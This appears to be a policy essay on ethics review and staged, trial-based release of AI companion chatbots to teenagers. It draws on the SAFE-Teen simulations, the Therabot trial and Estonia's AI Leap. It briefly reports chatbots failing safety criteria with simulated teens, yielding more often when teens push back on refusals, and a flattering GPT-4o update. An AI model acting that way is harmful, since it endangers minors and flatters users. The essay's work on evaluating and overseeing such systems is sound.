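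AI researchers who collect data from people often don't report an ethics review. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to read papers from 2021 to 2023 at two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI. About 9% of the papers involved collecting new data from people. Of these, 25.8% reported an independent ethics review and 17.5% reported consent. Some of the others may have obtained review or consent without reporting it. The share reporting a review was 53.6% at NeurIPS and 9.9% at AAAI. NeurIPS gives authors a checklist that asks about ethics approval, which may explain part of the gap.

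### Whether review could keep up

A company that changes its chatbot every few weeks wouldn't need a full review of every change, which would be unworkable with a median wait of 286 days. It could correct a crisis line's phone number without approval, and its own panel could approve a test comparing two greetings for adults. An outside board would review a new memory feature or personality for under-18s. Companies would be tempted to classify changes as needing less review than they do, so the board would have to check a sample of the changes it hadn't reviewed.

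For frequent updates, the board could approve a standing protocol that lets the company make certain kinds of changes without asking each time. The company might be free to improve the chatbot's algebra but need approval before changing how warmly it talks or how it responds to distress. Since changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together, the board would also compare the current version with the one it originally approved, perhaps twice a year.

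The Zurich case shows the risk of a standing protocol. According to the CMV Mod Team, the researchers cited a provision that let them apply for a group of studies before they had fully defined each one. A standing protocol with equally vague limits would let a company drift from what was approved in the same way. To prevent this, the protocol would have to list the changes the company may not make alone, and someone would have to read the actual conversations.

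Under the Code of Federal Regulations, existing review boards also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, as risks of the research. The rule stops boards from blocking a study because they dislike where its results might lead. They can still consider the study's effects on participants, including effects that appear years later. But the rule also means that if a company studied how to make a chatbot more persuasive to lonely teenagers, the board would have to ignore the effects of later using the findings on millions of them.

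SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, points out in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) that boards may count a study's benefits to society but not this kind of harm to society. The committee concluded that much AI research follows the rules but may not protect people adequately. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, Resnik, Hosseini and Cobb likewise think the rule against counting such harm unnecessarily restricts boards' moral responsibilities. A new body for reviewing releases wouldn't have to adopt that rule, and shouldn't, because its main task would be to judge the effects on millions of users.

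### Auditors and evaluators in 2026

American policy has recently moved towards outside checks on AI companies, but mainly for dangers other than those to children and other vulnerable people. A White House task force has given developers of frontier models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Six companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made the underlying commitments voluntarily. An external auditor could become more independent than a company panel, but a voluntary commitment gives the auditor no legal power to stop a release.

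The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House of Representatives, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This would combine independence, access to data and the power to refuse a release, and no existing panel has all three. The draft is not yet a bill before Congress, and most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law.

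The auditors are there to check the safety of frontier development, and the draft addresses dangerous capabilities and models that act in ways their developers didn't intend. Neither measure is mainly about harm to individual users. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that a duty of care senators discussed in September also concerned catastrophic risks. Even Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children, has treated the two problems separately. It signed a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that called for mandatory independent audits of advanced AI and mentioned child chatbot safety only as one of several other matters that deserved attention.

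Congress could add users' welfare to the evaluators' job. An evaluator already working inside OpenAI could see how real teenagers were doing, which outside testers posing as teenagers can't. But an expert on whether a model can break into computers may know little about adolescent depression, so the regulator would also need to hire people who understand it.

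## What a staged release to children would look like

Even a reviewer with the power to refuse a release needs evidence, and much of the evidence about a new product comes only from people using it. In a staged release, a company widens access in steps and must produce evidence of safety before each one.

Suppose a company wants to offer 13- to 17-year-olds a companion chatbot that remembers what they tell it, and expects 10 million of them to use it. This is a hard case, because a review board would struggle to approve open-ended companionship for healthy children. A homework tool could go through the same stages much faster.

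*Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025) turns van de Poel's sixteen conditions into four procedures for testing AI in schools. Researchers should test gradually, starting with prototypes in controlled settings, then running a field experiment, then repeating it with a representative sample. They should look for side effects and give pupils an easy way to report problems. They should register in advance how they expect the tool to work and what would make them stop. A public committee should be able to take over decisions about the riskier experiments.

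The procedures get stricter as the teacher does less. If a teacher stays in control and the AI only assists, Dekker and colleagues merely recommend the three rounds of testing. Once the teacher hands over some of the oversight, they would require all three and have the researchers actively ask pupils about problems. If no teacher is involved, the public committee must consider the experiment. A companion that a 14-year-old talks to in bed at night clearly belongs in this strictest group. Dekker and colleagues hadn't tried the procedures in practice, and they wrote them for researchers rather than companies, but a company could adapt them like this:

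| Stage | Who takes part | What the company measures | Who decides whether to go on | What stops it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated users | Software playing teenagers, in about 30,000 conversations | Failures on safety criteria written by clinicians | The company, once an outside board has checked the results | Any sexual role-play or help with self-harm, or a proper response to fewer than 95% of crises |
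| Adults | 6,000 volunteers for three months, half of them with the companion | Loneliness, sleep, dependence and serious events | The outside board | A clear rise in loneliness or dependence, or a serious event that the companion probably caused |
| Supervised teenagers | 300 volunteers for eight weeks, with 16- and 17-year-olds first | The same, plus every conversation | The outside board, if a public panel has agreed that healthy teenagers may take part | One serious event that the companion probably caused, or more bad replies than staff can correct promptly |
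| Regional release | 540,000 volunteers in 54 areas for six months, with the companion in half the areas | The same questionnaires, plus hospital records | A regulator, advised by a monitoring board | A difference between the two groups of areas that crosses a limit set in advance |
| General access | Any teenager who wants it and whose parent agrees | The same, plus a random sample of conversations | The regulator, which renews its permission yearly | A sign of serious harm that the company can't explain or fix by a deadline |

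In every stage with real teenagers, the company would need a parent's permission and the teenager's own assent.

### Simulated teenagers, then adults

A company can find many of the worst faults without involving a child. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play teenagers in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, based on 106 scenarios written by clinicians. It copied conversations at important moments and continued each copy differently. The simulated teenager might accept the chatbot's suggestion to tell a parent in one copy and reject it in another.

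The chatbots failed the safety criteria 43.3% of the time, but only 24.9% of the time when their standing instructions gave the user's age, put safety first and discouraged emotional dependence. These instructions cut the failure rate for emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but in conversations where self-harm came up, the failure rate for responding to it stayed close to 75%. Without the instructions, failure rates for diagnosis, medication and drug use rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back against a refusal.

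A chatbot with this average record would not get past the first stage. But a good record wouldn't prove a companion was safe for real teenagers. The conversations lasted at most 20 exchanges, and another language model scored them. Clinicians rated the simulated teenager "very realistic" in only 7 of 12 assessments. An outside board should keep some scenarios secret so that the company can't adjust its chatbot to pass them.

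OpenAI did something like this first stage for ChatGPT for Teens. It published evaluations of how its models handle difficult subjects with under-18s, but its launch announcement doesn't mention a staged trial with teenagers.

Adults come next because they can consent for themselves. The company should recruit mainly people aged 18 to 25, who are closest to teenagers in age and whom Prinstein still counts as adolescents. With 3,000 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in severe loneliness from 10% to about 12.3%. If the companion caused a rise that large in young adults, the company would have little reason to try it on 14-year-olds. A good result would be less informative about teenagers, since adults don't have to see the same classmates every day.

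### A small group with staff watching

The trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot shows what close supervision involves. Researchers at Dartmouth College had been developing it since 2019. They started the trial after more than 90% of an earlier version's replies had met good therapeutic practice, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*. They randomly assigned 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot, and another 104 to a waiting list. The Therabot group received daily prompts for four weeks, then had access without prompts for four more.

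Trained staff checked every reply after Therabot sent it and contacted the user if it was inappropriate, according to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* reports that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct Therabot, for instance when it gave medical advice.

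That is 28 interventions for 106 people. At the same rate, 10 million users would need about 2.6 million interventions in eight weeks. Ordinary teenagers would presumably need fewer than adults with these conditions, but even a tenth of that rate would mean 260,000. The trial therefore shows that a chatbot supervised by staff can help people, but not that it would be safe without the staff. Michael Heinz, who led the study, told Dartmouth that no such system was ready to work in mental health on its own.

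The waiting list also mattered because it gave the researchers a comparison group. After four weeks, average scores on a standard depression questionnaire had fallen by 6.1 points among Therabot users and by 2.6 points among people on the waiting list. Without the second figure, the researchers might have credited Therabot with the whole 6.1-point improvement, although people who hadn't used it improved by more than two-fifths as much. Even the remaining difference may come partly from the attention Therabot users received or from their expectations.

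A trial with teenagers would need staff on duty overnight, because Therabot's users sometimes wrote more in the middle of the night. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, an observational study of another mental health chatbot, two researchers reviewed anonymised transcripts twice a week. That may be enough to improve a chatbot, but it's too slow to help a 15-year-old who mentions suicide. The researchers also didn't measure how often their software missed a risk. A company whose staff read every conversation could easily measure this, and would need to do so before relying on such software in the regional release.

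It would be safer to include lonely and distressed teenagers towards the end of this stage, with more staff, than to have them first use the companion in the regional release. *I am here for you* (2025) reports that chatbots with a warm, relational style appeal especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents, so a company that tests its companion only on contented teenagers will learn little about the people most likely to use it. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off a safety alert and none needed a phone call, but the researchers had excluded people with suicidal thoughts, which a company can't do so easily in later stages.

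### What a small trial can rule out

Suppose 3,000 people use the companion and none has a severe event. The true risk could still be about 1 in 1,000 per user, which would mean about 10,000 severe events among 10 million teenagers. If each user's risk is p, the chance that none of n users has a severe event is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the rule of three, this chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, the highest risk reasonably consistent with seeing no events. If none of the 300 supervised teenagers has a severe event, the risk could still be about 1 in 100.

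This calculation assumes that someone would notice and record a severe event. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* reviewed studies of such chatbots and found that none of the studies defined what counted as an adverse event, and only two reported formal monitoring for adverse events. The company should define adverse events before the adult trial and ask people who drop out why they left.

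The rule of three is also of little use for events that happen anyway. Some teenagers in any large group will have a psychotic episode or attempt suicide even if they never use a chatbot, so the company has to find out whether these events become more common. For rare events, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the normal rate and p₂ is the rate with the companion. The 7.85 comes from accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm and wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. If the companion raises the rate from 1 to 2 per 10,000, each group needs about 235,000 people. A trial that large would expect about 24 events in one group and 47 in the other. With 3,000 people in each group, it would expect only about one event in total, far too few to compare the groups.

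The normal rates in this table are assumptions, but they show how quickly the numbers grow:

| Harm over six months | Normal rate | Rate with the companion | Teenagers needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe loneliness | 10% | 12% | 3,800 |
| Hospital treatment for self-harm | 20 per 10,000 | 25 per 10,000 | 141,000 |
| First psychotic episode | 1 per 10,000 | 2 per 10,000 | 235,000 |
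| Death by suicide | 4 per 100,000 | 4.4 per 100,000 | 41 million |

Small trials can therefore exclude common harms, such as a marked rise in loneliness or frequent bad advice in a crisis, but detecting a doubling of psychosis would take a regional release. A 10% rise in suicide would mean 40 extra deaths every six months among 10 million users, but a trial would need 41 million participants to detect it, more than the number of 13- to 17-year-olds in the United States. Counting deaths after general release wouldn't reliably reveal it either. The company would have to watch for earlier signs, such as more conversations about suicidal plans, and have outside experts examine each death for evidence that the companion contributed.

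### A release by region

Companies have already run randomised trials with schoolchildren. In one, Google DeepMind (2026) tested Gemini's tutoring mode by tracking the mathematics progress of 1,763 junior secondary students in 12 schools in Sierra Leone for eight weeks. A trial to detect rare psychological harms would need several hundred times as many participants.

The company should randomise whole areas rather than individual teenagers, because friends affect one another. If half of a class spends its evenings with AI companions, the other half may have fewer people to talk to, and a trial that randomised individuals would miss some of that harm. Teenagers would volunteer in all 54 areas, and those in the areas assigned to wait would keep their ordinary chatbot for six months.

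Randomising by area makes the trial larger, because areas already differ in how often teenagers fall ill. Suppose each area has 10,000 volunteers and the normal rate of psychotic episodes typically varies by about a quarter between areas. Detecting a doubling of that rate would then take about 27 areas, or 270,000 teenagers, in each group. With 100,000 volunteers per area, six areas in each group would be enough, but that means 600,000 teenagers per group. So a company should use many small areas, though not so small that friends often live on opposite sides of a boundary.

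The monitoring board must also decide in advance how strong the evidence of a difference must be for it to stop the trial. If it checked the results five times and stopped at the first difference that met the usual 5% standard, it would stop the trial of a harmless companion about 14% of the time. Boards usually avoid this by requiring stronger evidence at the early checks. Since the participants are children, the board might reasonably accept more false alarms than it would in an adult trial.

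Staff couldn't read every conversation at this scale. If 8% of the 270,000 teenagers with the companion set off an alert, as in the mental wellness pilot, clinicians would have to review alerts from about 21,600 teenagers. That is feasible for a large company, but the number would probably be higher, because the pilot excluded people with suicidal thoughts.

Stopping the trial could hurt teenagers who had become attached to the companion. The parents and psychologists interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) preferred "soft stops" to abrupt refusals when a conversation became risky. Ending a trial probably calls for the same care. Unless the danger was immediate, the company could close the companion to new users, tell existing ones when it would end, and offer them a person to talk to.

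### Which updates restart a stage

Testing would take at least eleven months from the adult trial to the end of the regional release, but companies often change their models within weeks. No companion would finish testing if every change restarted the whole process, but if no change did, the company could release a different companion from the one it had tested.

| Change | What the company repeats |
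| --- | --- |
| Corrected phone number for a crisis line | Nothing, but it records the change |
| Better algebra, or new wording in the standing instructions | The simulated conversations |
| New underlying model, personality or form of memory | The simulated conversations, the adult trial and the supervised group, then a comparison with the approved version |
| Messages that the companion sends first, or access for under-13s | Every stage |

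The company would have to test even changes in wording. In Mock and colleagues' study, new instructions alone removed almost three-quarters of the failures involving emotional dependence, and a careless edit could presumably do as much damage. If the simulated conversations showed a large change in how the companion handled distress or affection, the company would have to treat the edit like a new personality.

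A new underlying model is the hardest case because it could change almost anything. Instead of repeating the regional release, the company could randomly give some teenagers the new version and others the approved one. With about 3,500 in each group, it could expect to rule out a rise of more than two percentage points in severe loneliness if the two versions were equally safe. It could then introduce the new version area by area, in random order, while the monitoring board watched for rarer harms. GPT-4o's flattering update went from a small test to all users in two days, which left no time for these steps.

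The company would also have to keep the same model throughout each trial, except for urgent safety fixes, and might update the teenagers' version only once a year. Teenagers would then use an older version than adults, perhaps with faults that newer models lack. That could be a real loss for mathematics, but it seems worth accepting for a companion in order to know what teenagers are talking to. If an urgent fix changed the companion's manner, the company should make the fix immediately and run the skipped tests afterward.

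### Estonia's school programme

Estonia has tried something like a staged release with a much less risky product. Its national programme, AI Leap, gives students a version of ChatGPT that asks them questions before it helps. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, teachers got premium chatbots in August 2025, about 900 students tested the app between October and December, and it opened to students nationally in late January 2026. The programme covers roughly 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11. The University of Tartu, working with Stanford and OpenAI, is running a randomised trial of how the app affects learning, with findings due later in 2026.

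The release grew from 900 students to 20,000 in one step. Even if none of the 900 had come to serious harm, the risk could still have been 1 in 300, or about 67 of the 20,000 students. The independent risk assessment ran from 22 January to 30 June, according to AI Leap, so the experts did most of their work after students had begun using the app. One of the twelve risks they identified was that students might treat AI as human and withdraw from other people. Ivo Visak, who runs the programme, compared it to "building a plane while it's flying" in an interview with Thian, in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*.

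For a homework tool, this was probably cautious enough. Between 64% and 90% of Estonian students were already using commercial AI tools for schoolwork. AI Leap gave them one that is meant to make them think, and it doesn't use their conversations to train the model. The programme also treats age groups differently. It is expanding across general and vocational education in the 2026/27 school year, according to Eurydice's *Estonia AI Leap initiative enhance learning and teaching*. But its chief operations officer told an Irish parliamentary committee that primary pupils would have to wait for a study of its impact, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*.

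The same procedure would be too quick for a companion, and Estonia's experience shows that schoolwork and companionship are hard to keep apart. Visak told Thian that students use AI tools like diaries, mixing schoolwork with personal matters. A new Estonian law treats these chats as private correspondence, so teachers can't read them without the student's consent. A supervised trial of a companion in Estonia would therefore need each teenager to agree to let staff read the chats. Therabot's users agreed to this, according to MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety*.

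### Keeping children out instead

A simpler policy is to exclude children. Character.AI did this in 2025 when it ended open-ended chats for under-18s. Schools have begun to do it too. In September 2026, Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* reported that New York City had announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school students, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students.

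Excluding children protects them immediately and doesn't require any child to take part in a trial. It is a sensible starting point for AI companions, because nobody has shown that they do children lasting good. The case for exclusion is weaker for homework help, which carries less risk. The bans also cover only school use, so a student can still open an ordinary chatbot at home, where no teacher can notice how it affects their work.

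If children are permanently excluded, nobody finds out whether they would have benefited, as happened when companies tested drugs only on adults. But a temporary exclusion can be the first step of a staged release. New York's ban exempts high schools, and Estonia also began with its older students. New York could compare how high school students learn with and without AI, then use the results to decide about younger ones. This only works if someone does the research and says what result would end the ban.

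Staging a release can also harm teenagers, as defenders of quick release will point out. If the companion would reduce severe loneliness from 10% to 8%, delaying it by a year would leave an extra 200,000 of the 10 million teenagers severely lonely. That harm is serious and a good reason to give reviewers deadlines. But before the trials, nobody knows whether the companion would reduce the number of lonely teenagers by 200,000 or increase it by as many. Unlike a ban, the regional release would also give half the volunteers the companion immediately.

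Teenagers can also get around any restriction by claiming to be adults, which would weaken the regional trial as well as a ban. If 30% of teenagers in the waiting areas got the companion through adult accounts, the comparison would be between 1.3 and 2 psychotic episodes per 10,000 instead of 1 and 2. The trial would then need about 530,000 teenagers in each group rather than 235,000, even before allowing for differences between areas. The company could ask volunteers confidentially what they were using and enlarge the trial if necessary. A staged release at least lets some teenagers use the companion without lying about their age, and with safeguards suited to it. A teenager who evades a ban with an adult account gets the adult version, and the company counts any harm as harm to an adult.

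Others may move to a less careful product. A 15-year-old whom Character.AI turned away could open a rival companion app the same evening, and stricter rules for well-known companies might make this more common. This is a strong objection to relying on one company's restraint, but a weaker one to a rule that covers every companion app offered to children, though some teenagers would still find foreign apps or run a model on their own computers. The regional trial could measure this by asking teenagers in the waiting areas what they used instead. If those teenagers did worse than the ones with the companion, that would count in the companion's favour, but it wouldn't excuse a company that could have offered something safer.

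Voluntary staging is unlikely to last, because a company that spends a year on trials may lose its young users to a rival that launches immediately. Dekker and colleagues warn that very strict rules can drive companies to more lenient countries. A government can limit both problems by applying the same stages to any company that offers a companion to children in its country, wherever the company is based. It could also give companies a commercial reason to do the research by granting the first companion to pass every stage a head start over its rivals, like the one Congress offers drug companies for paediatric studies.
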